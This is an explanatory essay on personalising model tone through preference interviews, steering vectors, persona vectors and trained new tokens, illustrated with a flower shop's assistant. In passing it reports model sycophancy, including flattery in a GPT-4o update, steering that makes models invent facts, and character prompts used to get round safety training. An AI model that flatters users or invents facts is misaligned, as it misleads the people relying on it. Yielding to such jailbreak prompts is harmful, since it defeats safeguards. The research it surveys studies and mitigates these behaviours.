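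The models are old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,300 preferences of 100 invented users. Scores fell as the users expressed their preferences less explicitly, from direct statements to hints spread over several conversations. The decline was steepest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, perhaps because the other models made little use of preferences in any form.

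Models also struggled to extend a preference to a new area, such as from cruelty-free cosmetics to environmentally friendly cleaning products. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) found that current personalisation methods favour preferences similar in meaning to what the user's profile contains and do worse when the connection is less direct, which may explain this difficulty.

These benchmarks can't show that words are better than choices for tone or style. Their designers started with preferences that fit in a sentence and then disguised them, which gave stating the preference a built-in advantage. They couldn't have produced the result in the table's first row for a preference that nobody can state.

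### Preferences that form during the questions

Some people have no settled preference until they are asked about it. One participant in Holter and colleagues' study had said that a good narrative essay needs clarity. When Attrify asked whether that was all, the participant thought of other qualities, writing that "the question provoked my thought process". But another participant reported that Attrify kept asking whether stories should leave loose ends, which the participant didn't care about. A third felt that its requests for clarification revealed a "fundamental absence of taste".

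It is hard to tell whether a question has uncovered a preference or created one. In Li and colleagues' study, people judged the test cases after their interviews, so if a question had changed someone's mind about stealing bread, the new opinion would have counted as the correct answer. The study shows that interviews help a model predict what people think afterwards, which may differ from what they thought before.

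A preference that forms during questioning may still be useful to the flower shop, because staff who have never considered whether to offer refunds unprompted need to decide at some point. But the system's questions and suggested dimensions could steer that decision, and staff might then approve a summary because it sounds reasonable. They can remove a wrong inference, such as a liking for long replies, by editing the summary's sentences, but the film results show that approval is weak evidence of accuracy. Staff could set aside some choices they made before seeing any questions or sentences, then check whether the edited summary predicts those choices better than the original summary does.

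## Setting tone and character with steering vectors

A developer could also give the shop's staff a dial for the warmth of replies. The developer adds a steering vector for warmth, and the dial sets its strength, α, which can be adjusted until the staff like what they read. Nobody then has to agree on what "slightly warmer" means. Whether the dial is worth building depends on how far α can be changed before the text gets worse, and on how much a good prompt could achieve on its own.

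### Steering and prompting on the same summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) compared steering vectors with prompts in *Beyond Multiple Choice*. They had 13 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarise chats, news articles and scientific papers. For sentiment, readability and toxicity, they built each vector from 100 pairs of texts that Claude 3 Sonnet had written to differ mainly in that attribute. They built the topic vectors from written descriptions of 50 news topics. The prompts added a phrase such as "using simple and easy to understand language" to the request for a summary.

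The table gives average scores for news summaries written by the smallest Llama model, which has one billion parameters. Positive steering strengths push the summaries towards positive sentiment, simpler language, more of the chosen topic and more toxicity.

| Measure | α = −2 | α = −1 | Prompt against | Neutral prompt | Prompt for | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
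| School grade of the text | 14.3 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Braun and colleagues conclude that steering gives stronger control than prompting. For sentiment and topic, this is clearly true at a strength of 2. At a strength of 1, the two are about equal, and prompting did better at making the text more difficult. In larger models, which follow prompts better, the researchers found the two methods about equally effective.

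Strong steering damaged the quality of the text, while the prompts had a negligible effect on it. To check their automatic measures, the researchers had GPT-5-mini rate 250 summaries at different strengths of readability steering on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Strength | Faithful to the source | Fluent | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| −0.5 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
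| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

The summaries were already about as simple as they would get at a strength of 0.5, and increasing it further only made them worse. Steering could change the text more in the other direction, where a strength of −1 made it much more complex with little loss of quality.

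As the steering vectors were strengthened, the models first invented facts that suited the requested attribute, more often for sentiment than for readability. In one article, Finnair faced criticism on social media for its statements about flying over Ukraine. In the summary generated with the sentiment vector at 1.5, people praised Finnair for reassuring its passengers. At higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the attribute. Toxicity was the extreme case, because the models' safety training suppressed it until the vector was strong enough to make the text incoherent as well.

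Combining prompting with steering worked best, but only at moderate steering strengths. With a matching prompt, Gemma 3 12B needed a strength of only 0.5 to move the average sentiment about halfway to either end of the scale, while steering alone needed about 1.5. Part of this gain must come from the prompt itself, which accounts for much of the effect in larger models. Above a strength of about 1, the combination harmed quality more than steering alone did.

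A second study supports combining steering with written instructions. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) tested four models on formatting instructions, such as dividing an answer into sections. Adding a learned form of steering to the written instruction raised average accuracy from 72% to 88%, while coherence fell from 87 to 84 out of 100.

### Whether readers notice

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) used human ratings rather than the automatic scores that Braun and colleagues relied on. A style vector is a steering vector for one style, computed by comparing texts in that style with texts in several contrasting styles. The researchers used a set of about 54,000 Reddit comments, which people had labelled by emotion, to build a vector for each of six emotions. They added each vector at every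 layer of a version of Llama 3 8B.

The model answered 19 prompts, such as a request to comment on a customer's review of a business, at eight steering strengths from 0 to 0.35. The final sample had 190 participants, ten for each prompt, who each rated 48 texts for all six emotions and for comprehensibility on scales from 0 to 7. The table shows the average rating for the emotion that the vector was meant to add.

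| Emotion | Without steering | At 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Ratings rose with strength for five of the emotions, although joy peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and then fell. Surprise never responded. The text stayed clear up to about 0.15 and became harder to understand after that, so the largest increases in the table come from text that had already deteriorated. (The effect sizes in the paper's abstract, such as 0.616 for disgust, measure how much ratings depended on which emotion the researchers targeted. The figure for strength was 0.291.)

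Readers also noticed emotions that the vector didn't target. They saw more disgust and sadness when it targeted anger, and more sadness when it targeted fear. An automatic classifier picked up the disgust but missed most of the other overlaps. Braun and colleagues found that steering one attribute hardly affected the others, except that steering towards toxicity also made sentiment more negative. They measured this automatically, so human readers might have noticed more.

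Diallo and colleagues describe α as a "single fader" for the emotion, and their results largely justify the comparison. But they did not test prompts, so the study can't show whether asking for a more fearful text would have worked as well. Individual readers also disagreed a good deal, though averages over ten readers were fairly reliable for every emotion except surprise. A shop that set α by one employee's judgment might therefore choose a different setting from the one its customers would prefer.

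### A benchmark that prompting won

Prompting did best in the largest early comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested about a dozen methods on two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 500 concepts for each layer studied. The model had to answer ordinary requests while working in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Most methods used 144 training examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept.

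A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it responded to the request (r) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the score zero. An answer that includes the concept but is gibberish therefore scores zero. The table gives results for interventions at layer 20 and later results that Heyman and Vandeputte report on the same test.

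| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Best steering vector in the original study | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary steering vector | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| *Later:* vector trained on preferences | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| *Later:* HyperSteer | 0.74 | 1.09 |
| *Later:* Heyman and Vandeputte's best method | 0.87 | 1.12 |

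Braun and colleagues used ordinary steering vectors. A second method steers with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into thousands of features, which another model then labels in words. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) defends this method, arguing that it can outperform simple baselines. The paper sets a separate strength for each feature because some need more than others.

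The later methods changed the ranking, but only just, and the successful ones are more complicated than a fixed vector. HyperSteer trains a second network to work out an intervention from the user's request and a written steering instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte trained theirs to imitate what a prompt does inside the model. They had noticed that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary vector adds the same amount everywhere. Their method lets the activation h decide how much to add:

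h becomes h + α × max(0, h · w + b) × v

The weights w and the number b come from training. If h · w + b is negative, the token stays unchanged. This method beat prompting by 0.04 points on the larger model. The margin was wider on the smaller model, but the answers were noticeably less relevant to the request.

AxBench provides little evidence about tone. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that the benchmark's concepts are often fine-grained, because they come from the features of sparse autoencoders, and that its test requests are a general sample rather than designed for each concept. Mentioning a bridge is also a different task from sounding kind. Because every concept in the benchmark starts as a written description, it cannot show whether steering helps with an attribute that nobody can describe.

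### From a written trait to a persona vector

The same limit applies to persona vectors, which researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed for character traits. According to Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), the procedure needs only the name of a trait and a description of it. As Heyman and Vandeputte set it up, it runs as follows for sycophancy:

1. A language model reads the description and writes five instructions that encourage flattery, five that discourage it, and 40 questions that give an assistant the chance to flatter. Half of the questions are for building the vector and half for testing it.
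2. The researchers combine each instruction with each of the first 20 questions, which gives 100 prompts for flattery and 100 against it. The model answers each prompt ten times.
3. A judging model scores the answers. The researchers discard incoherent ones, and those in which the model did not do as instructed.
4. They compute a steering vector from the activations for the two sets of answers.
5. They add the resulting vector while the model answers the remaining questions, without any instruction about flattery, and score the answers again.

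Anthropic tried this on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With the sycophancy vector added, the models flattered the user, which confirmed that the vector affects the trait rather than merely correlating with it. The company's summary gives examples but no scores. Heyman and Vandeputte report scores averaged over sycophancy, evil and hallucination (making up facts). The table compares methods at the same level of coherence, on a scale where 100 is the strongest expression of a trait.

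| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Ordinary persona vector at one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vectors at all layers, fixed amount | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors at all layers, amount varies by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

When the text had to stay as coherent as prompted text, the ordinary vector had between a third and a half of the prompt's effect. The trained vectors matched prompting. Most of the improvement came from training the vectors and applying them at every layer, and varying the steering strength from token to token added little.

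Persona vectors may be more useful for observing a model than for directing it. The sycophancy vector becomes active before the model starts a flattering answer, so a developer can use it as a warning. Developers can also use it to find risky training data. When Anthropic trained models on real conversations, the models trained on those that activated the vector most strongly became the most sycophantic. Some of these conversations, such as requests for romantic role-play, did not look like flattery to a person or to a judging model.

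Subtracting the vector after training reduced an unwanted trait, such as flattery, but also made the model less capable. Adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards worked better. The vector produces the flattery needed to match the training data, so the model learns less of it. This method preserved nearly all of the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

A persona vector lets users measure and adjust a trait, but they must already have a concept of the trait and be able to name it. Such a tool might have helped OpenAI catch the flattery in its GPT-4o update before release if someone had thought to ask for a sycophancy vector. The testers who felt that the model was "slightly off" had no trait to enter.

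In a separate study of character as a whole, Anthropic researchers had three open models play 275 characters, from editor to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. The characters differed most along a direction that ran from roles such as consultant and analyst to roles such as hermit and leviathan. This direction closely matched the difference between the models' normal assistant character and all the others. The researchers named every character, but they did not have to define the direction in advance.

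Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more willing to take on other identities. Some models invented a human past, and at high strengths they wrote mystical prose whatever the question. The models also drifted that way without steering in conversations that resembled therapy, and when users asked for a more personal voice in writing. To prevent this, the researchers intervened only when the activation left its normal range. This roughly halved harmful responses to prompts that used a character to get round the safety training, without lowering scores on tests of ability. Braun and colleagues similarly skipped any token that already showed enough of the attribute. This reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control.

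### Vectors built from examples alone

The shop's staff could build a vector without writing a description by sorting old replies into those they would send again and those they would not. Diallo and colleagues see this as an advantage of style vectors, which can reproduce differences among texts even when those differences are "difficult to verbalize explicitly".

Their own experiment doesn't test this claim, because the Reddit comments were labelled with words such as "joy" and "fear". The other vectors in these comparisons also depend on words, since language models wrote the example texts from a description or a named attribute. The closest test comes from the research on risk, where vectors built from a model's own choices changed its choices, while vectors built from descriptions mostly changed how it talked about itself. That gives some reason to think the shop's sorted replies could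 produce a useful vector, but none of these studies built one for a tone that its users could recognise without being able to name.

The shop would probably have enough examples. Braun (2025) studied 36 kinds of behaviour in the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and found that, for most of them, a vector from 100 pairs of examples pointed in nearly the same direction as one from 500. However, the two examples in each pair differed only in a one-word or one-letter answer. Real replies also differ in subject and length, and the vector would partly encode those differences too. Without a description of what the vector should contain, the staff can only judge it by reading what the steered model writes.

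### Why some attributes steer poorly

An average can hide many failures. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of steering on one question at a time. They used the same 36 behaviours, with Llama 2 7B answering multiple-choice questions. If s is the score that the model gives an answer before it converts scores into probabilities, then

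effect = [s(matching) − s(other)] with steering − [s(matching) − s(other)] without steering

where the matching answer is the one that shows the desired behaviour. A negative effect means that steering made the behaviour less likely. This happened for about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% for the most dependable behaviour to 50% for the least, where steering was as likely to backfire on a question as to help.

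The researchers tried seven ways of presenting the examples, with and without instructions or sample answers. None worked clearly better than the others, although the resulting vectors sometimes pointed in very different directions. Success depended instead on the behaviour being steered, and two geometric measurements helped to predict which behaviours could be steered well.

The first is how far the examples agree. Each pair of examples gives its own difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors a and b point the same way:

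cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Suppose two pairs of examples give the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their average is (1, 0), and each has a similarity of almost 1 with it. Two other pairs might give (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their average is also (1, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.45 with it, because the larger component of each difference cancels out in the average. The steering vector is the same in both cases, but it describes the second two pairs poorly. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals for behaviours with higher agreement between pairs.

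The second measurement is how cleanly the vector separates the two kinds of example. The researchers placed every example on the line between the two averages. The examples formed two tight, separate groups for behaviours that steered well, but the groups overlapped for the others. In the thesis, both measurements had statistically significant correlations with how well a behaviour could be steered. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for many behaviours.

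This could explain why some kinds of tone are hard to adjust with a steering vector. A warm reply to a mourner has little in common on the surface with a warm reply to a bride, and if a model represents them differently, their average may suit neither. Surprise may have failed in the emotion study for a similar reason, since a surprise can be good or bad, but Diallo and colleagues did not test this. A developer can at least measure how well the examples agree before using them. The evidence for doing so comes from multiple-choice questions and a single model released in 2023, so it may not fully apply to written replies.

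### Combining vectors

The shop wants replies that are warm, brief and in the customer's language. The simplest approach is to add one vector for each attribute. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* on four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The attributes they combined included the language of the answer and conciseness, and they added each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone.

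Each vector worked alone at a suitable layer and strength. Together, they generally scored lower than a prompt asking for a short answer in the target language, and their results varied more between languages. The score may overstate how well the combination worked, because it keeps rising as answers get shorter. One answer that the researchers list as a success explains vaccination in German in about a dozen words, with grammatical mistakes.

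Their explanation is again geometric. If the vector for conciseness is (1, 0) and the one for German is (0, 1), they are at right angles, so adding German doesn't change conciseness. If the vector for German is (0.6, 0.8), each unit of German also adds 0.6 units of conciseness. The language and conciseness vectors were nearly at right angles in most layers but overlapped slightly in the later ones. The overlap was greater for languages that the model splits into more tokens, which suggests that the language vector also encoded something about length.

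Kang and colleagues present this as a conjecture. The overlap was small, so it may not account for the whole shortfall. Even when the vectors for two attributes are at right angles inside the model, readers may not perceive the attributes as separate, as the overlap between anger and disgust in the emotion study suggests.

### Who can use the dial

Steering strengths have no common scale across set-ups. Kang and colleagues used strengths from 1 to 8 for Llama and from 10 to 80 for Qwen. In the emotion study, strengths above 0.35 often ruined the text, while Braun and colleagues could usually go up to 1 without much harm. A shop that got the warmth it wanted at 0.4 would have to search again if it changed the model, the layer or the way it built the vector. If it kept the set-up fixed, it could reuse exactly the same setting.

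Wu (2025), the lead researcher on AxBench, argues in *On representation steering* that replacing long prompts with steering saves little computation, although steering is sometimes promoted for this purpose. Once a conversation reaches a few thousand tokens, even a 400-token instruction adds well under 1% to the computation, while vectors take extra work to build and install. Wu sees a better case for steering when a model must reliably avoid something. A user can write a message that overrides an instruction in the prompt, but some trained interventions have withstood such attacks.

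All of this requires access to the model's activations, which the model's developer has, as does anyone who runs an open model on their own computer. Every experiment described here used open models. A florist who uses ChatGPT or Claude through an app or the standard programming interface cannot add a vector unless the company provides a setting that does it.

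## Teaching a model a new word

A steering vector acts on a model from outside the prompt. Researchers can also use examples to train a neologism, a new token that users write in a prompt like any other word. The flower shop could train "florm" on replies that its staff like. Staff could then ask for a florm reply to a complaint, or one that is florm but shorter.

### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues proposed such tokens in a 2025 position paper. They start from the premise that some concepts belong only to people, others belong only to machines, and even those that seem shared may differ in detail. One of their examples is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which surprised expert players and whose general idea people still do not understand. Other researchers have extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters,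 so people can learn at least some machine concepts. Hewitt and colleagues see controlling a model and understanding it as communication problems that new words would help with.

Using an existing word for a model's concept can also mislead researchers. For example, OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new name would remind researchers that the network's concept probably differs from the human one.

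Besides the objection that a long enough description could replace any new word, they answer several others. To the objection that models will come to share human concepts as they grow, they reply that models with superhuman abilities will have more concepts that people lack. This is a good reason to want words for a machine's concepts, but a weaker reason to want them for attributes such as warmth, which a more capable model may understand better. To the objection that a complete map of a network's internal workings would make new words unnecessary, they reply that such maps are hard to scale up, and that biologists have mapped every connection in a worm's nervous system without gaining a meaningful understanding of it.

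Even if the premise is false and the model and the staff share a concept of warmth, training a new word on the right replies might still teach the model how much warmth the shop wants.

### From pictures to text

The technique first appeared in image generation, as textual inversion. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, started with three to five pictures of something, such as a particular teapot. They added a placeholder word and adjusted only the numbers that represented it, until the image generator produced similar pictures when given "A photo of" followed by the new word. Users could then ask for the same object on a beach or in an oil painting.

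Gal and colleagues also asked people to describe each object well enough for an artist to recreate it, with a limit of either 12 or 30 words. Images generated from these captions missed fine details, such as the teapot's colour pattern, which the learned word captured better. This is some of the most direct evidence that a learned word can convey what people's descriptions leave out. But the comparison is based on sample images, and a longer description might have captured more of the pattern.

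Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on text with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. It has five steps:

1. Add a token to the model's vocabulary and give it an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model. The embedding starts as a copy of an unrelated word's, such as "accurate" or "single".
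2. Freeze all the model's other parameters.
3. Add a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" to ordinary questions, with the new token in the blank.
4. Pair each question with a preferred response that has the attribute and a rejected one that shows the model's default behaviour.
5. Adjust the embedding to make the preferred responses more probable.

For the last step, let g be the change in a response's log probability since training began. Training minimises

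loss = −log σ(β × [g(preferred) − g(rejected)]) − log σ(β × g(preferred))

where σ is the function that preference models use to turn scores into probabilities, and β is a fixed number. The first term rewards a wider gap between the two responses. The second prevents the model from widening the gap by making both responses less probable. Suppose β is 0.2. The loss starts at 1.39, and falls to 0.44 if g is 5 for the preferred response and −5 for the rejected one. If g is −5 and −15, the gap is just as wide, but the loss rises to 1.44.

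Because the other parameters stay frozen, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the token is absent. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this. However, adding a token, like adding a steering vector, requires access to the model itself.

### Seven simple concepts

Hewitt and colleagues trained a separate token for each of seven concepts, using 700 questions with three responses each. They measured how much of the distance to the target behaviour each token covered:

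distance closed = (score with token − default score) ÷ (target score − default score)

Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences by default, and the single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. With the token, Gemma's answers averaged 1.9 sentences, so the token closed 98% of the gap (41.0 of 41.7 sentences). A figure above 100% means the model went further than the examples.

The table also gives results for two ways of putting the token's meaning back into English, a long description and a one-word synonym.

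| Concept | New token | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The tokens worked almost perfectly except for long answers. They also worked for most of a small set of topics from AxBench. Combining two tokens in one prompt was harder. The average was 52% for tokens trained on a single form of request and 76% for tokens trained on 16 forms, some of them negative ("Give me a not ___ answer").

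### Asking the model to define the word

The long descriptions come from self-verbalisation, Hewitt and colleagues' term for asking the model what the new token means. Gemma had seen only examples of each concept, not a definition. The researchers asked Gemma 12 questions about each token, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction. In a plug-in test, they then replaced the token in the prompt with that instruction and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way.

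The average of 83% shows that a model can often recover a usable description of a simple concept from examples. But adequate words for all seven concepts existed before the tokens did. The researchers had named the concepts in advance, and had produced the target responses by giving a strong model plain instructions such as "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible." The result therefore doesn't show how much of a subtler attribute a description would capture.

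The average also depends heavily on one concept, "like". Without it, the descriptions average 92% and the tokens 90%. Gemma used "like" constantly in its answers about that token, but described the token as a focus on single, isolated thoughts. Gemini's summary mentioned "like" as a filler, perhaps because the word appeared so often in Gemma's answers. The 32% may therefore overstate how well Gemma could describe the token.

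A high score doesn't guarantee an accurate description. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, but the training examples were meant to be factually wrong or flawed answers. The description still scored 127% because the test measured only how wrong the answers were.

Some synonyms seem to reflect the word whose embedding the token started from. The token for "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The token for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

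Larger models can also fail to describe a token that they can apply. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained a token for reckless advice about extreme sports on three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. The models were at least 93% accurate at judging whether an answer contained the attribute and which of two answers contained more of it. But when asked for a one-word meaning, Qwen most often answered "imbalance", and "risky" and "careless" were less common. Gemma's most common answer was "understand" and OLMo's was "entity".

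Africa and Holmes trained their tokens on questions as well as requests. In pilot tests on smaller models, tokens trained only on requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" failed as names for their concept in 11 of 12 cases, because the models couldn't reliably use them to recognise or compare examples. A token that works in requests may therefore not work as a word in other sentences.

### The "lack" answer

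In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the single-sentence token. Gemma's response described the token as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as a synonym. The researchers then asked the original Gemma questions followed by "Give me a lack answer". One tiramisu recipe ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The average response length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

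The word "lack" had the same effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been exposed to the token. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they reliably change a model's behaviour in ways people wouldn't expect from their meaning. Few people would read "a lack answer" as a request for brevity, although the researchers didn't test this. Asking for "a record answer" left the average length unchanged, so odd phrasing alone doesn't explain the effect.

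Ordinary prompts could have the same problem. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer raised Gemma's flattery score from 1.6 to 3.3 out of 10. A florist who wrote "unrivaled service" into an assistant's instructions might get more compliments without asking for them.

### A concept that is harder to describe

Hewitt and colleagues also trained three tokens together. One stood for shorter answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one, called "likely", for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to Gemma's usual answer. The last concept has an exact definition, but Gemma can't use it to write such an answer because it has no access to Gemini's probabilities.

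They compared the tokens with few-shot prompting, where the prompt included five sample answers. The table shows how often the answers were more probable under Gemini, whether or not the prompt asked for that.

| Request | Few-shot prompting | New tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 28% | 67% |
| Short | 52% | 72% |
| Numerical | 20% | 10% |
| Numerical and likely | 11% | 24% |
| Short, numerical and likely | 24% | 67% |

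Few-shot prompting did badly on the harder concept, but it was better than the tokens at producing short answers when the prompt asked only for those (92% against 74%). When the prompt asked for all three, few-shot prompting scored 0.39 overall and the tokens scored 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The token for short answers made answers more probable slightly more often than the "likely" token did. Much of the harder concept may therefore be brevity, which we already have a word for. But brevity can't explain the whole effect, because adding "likely" to a request for numbers raised the share of more probable answers from 10% to 24%, although only 4% of those answers were short.

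The comparison also favoured the tokens, because they were trained on hundreds of examples while each prompt contained five. The researchers didn't report how well a written instruction, such as a description of Gemini's style, would have worked.

### Comparisons with other channels

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared tokens with fine-tuning and plain instructions. They trained Mistral 7B to give answers under 50 words, and answers suitable for schoolchildren. The table shows how much of the distance to the target each method closed.

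| Method | Short answers | Answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| New token | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | −16.5% | 60.3% |
| Both tokens in one prompt | 84.5% | 23.4% |

The token beat fine-tuning with only 4,096 trained numbers instead of 3.4 million. But fine-tuning made the model repeat itself endlessly in some answers, which is why its average for short answers is negative. Measured by the median answer, fine-tuning closed 86.9% of the distance. Park and colleagues used the same training settings for both methods and acknowledge that they didn't look for the best settings for fine-tuning. The written instruction is a more informative comparison. It did as well as the token on length and clearly better on writing for children, the attribute closer to tone.

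Examples in a prompt can also replace a trained token if the model is strong enough. For each of five concepts, Hewitt and colleagues gave models ten training examples and told them to infer the meaning of a made-up word. Gemma closed only 46% of the distance on average, but Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96%, close to what the trained tokens achieved on Gemma. A florist who can't add a token to ChatGPT could define "florm" this way.

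Follow-up studies from 2026 mostly find that tokens and ordinary words work about equally well, at least for attributes with a clear definition. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a token on 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations, with no examples of the behaviour. Telling Llama 3.1 8B not to generate what the token stood for reduced made-up answers from 28.7% to 21.9%, while using the word "hallucinations" instead reduced them to 19.1%. Both instructions worked mainly by making the model decline more questions, including some it would have answered correctly.

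In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues trained tokens to reproduce the effect of written instructions about language, length and format. Single tokens worked about as well as the instructions. On unfamiliar combinations of three requirements, Qwen3 8B met all three in 54.0% of cases with instructions, 59.5% with tokens and 62.9% with both. The researchers chose requirements that a program could check, and left tone and style to future work.

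Whether separately trained tokens can be combined seems to depend on how they were trained. Park and colleagues' two tokens interfered with each other. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) had more success with two forms of logical argument. They trained 20 tokens for each form on tasks that mixed that form with other skills. A small Llama model could then use both forms in one text, though no training task had combined the two.

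Berthon and colleagues also found a case where an existing word worked better than a description. They asked several models to apply a rule to strings of ones and zeros after seeing three examples. Naming the rule "XOR" helped much more than explaining it. For a related rule, "XNOR", neither the name nor the explanation helped. "XOR" appears about 15 times as often as "XNOR" in recent text, so the models had probably learned its meaning from use, much as a model learns the meaning of a new token in training.

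### Testing an attribute that nobody can name

None of these experiments shows that a token can teach a language model an attribute that people recognise but can't describe. Most of them, like AxBench, began with a written instruction or definition.

An early trial in Hewitt and colleagues' position paper suggests how such a test could begin. Gemma rated several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a token on the highest- and lowest-rated answers without saying what made an answer good. When Gemma was later asked for a response that was "extremely" good in the token's sense, it rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when it was asked for an "extremely not" good one. People's ratings could replace Gemma's.

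The shop's staff would first judge a few hundred pairs of replies, each person working independently. The two replies in each pair would answer the same message and be about the same length. If the staff didn't agree more often than chance, there would be no shared attribute to teach. If they did, they would describe the attribute as well as they could, and a developer would train a token on their choices.

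The same model would then answer new messages in four ways: with the description, with the description and a selection of the judged replies, with the token, and with a token trained on randomly shuffled choices. Staff would compare the answers without knowing which method produced each one. If the token beat the description but not the prompt with examples, the examples would explain its advantage, and the shop would not need a new word. If it beat both, it would have conveyed something that the staff had failed to put into the prompt.

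The developer could then ask the model to describe the token and run the plug-in test on the description. If the description worked as well as the token, the staff would have words for the attribute. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the attribute might be difficult to put into words, or the model might just be bad at describing it, as OLMo was with reckless advice.
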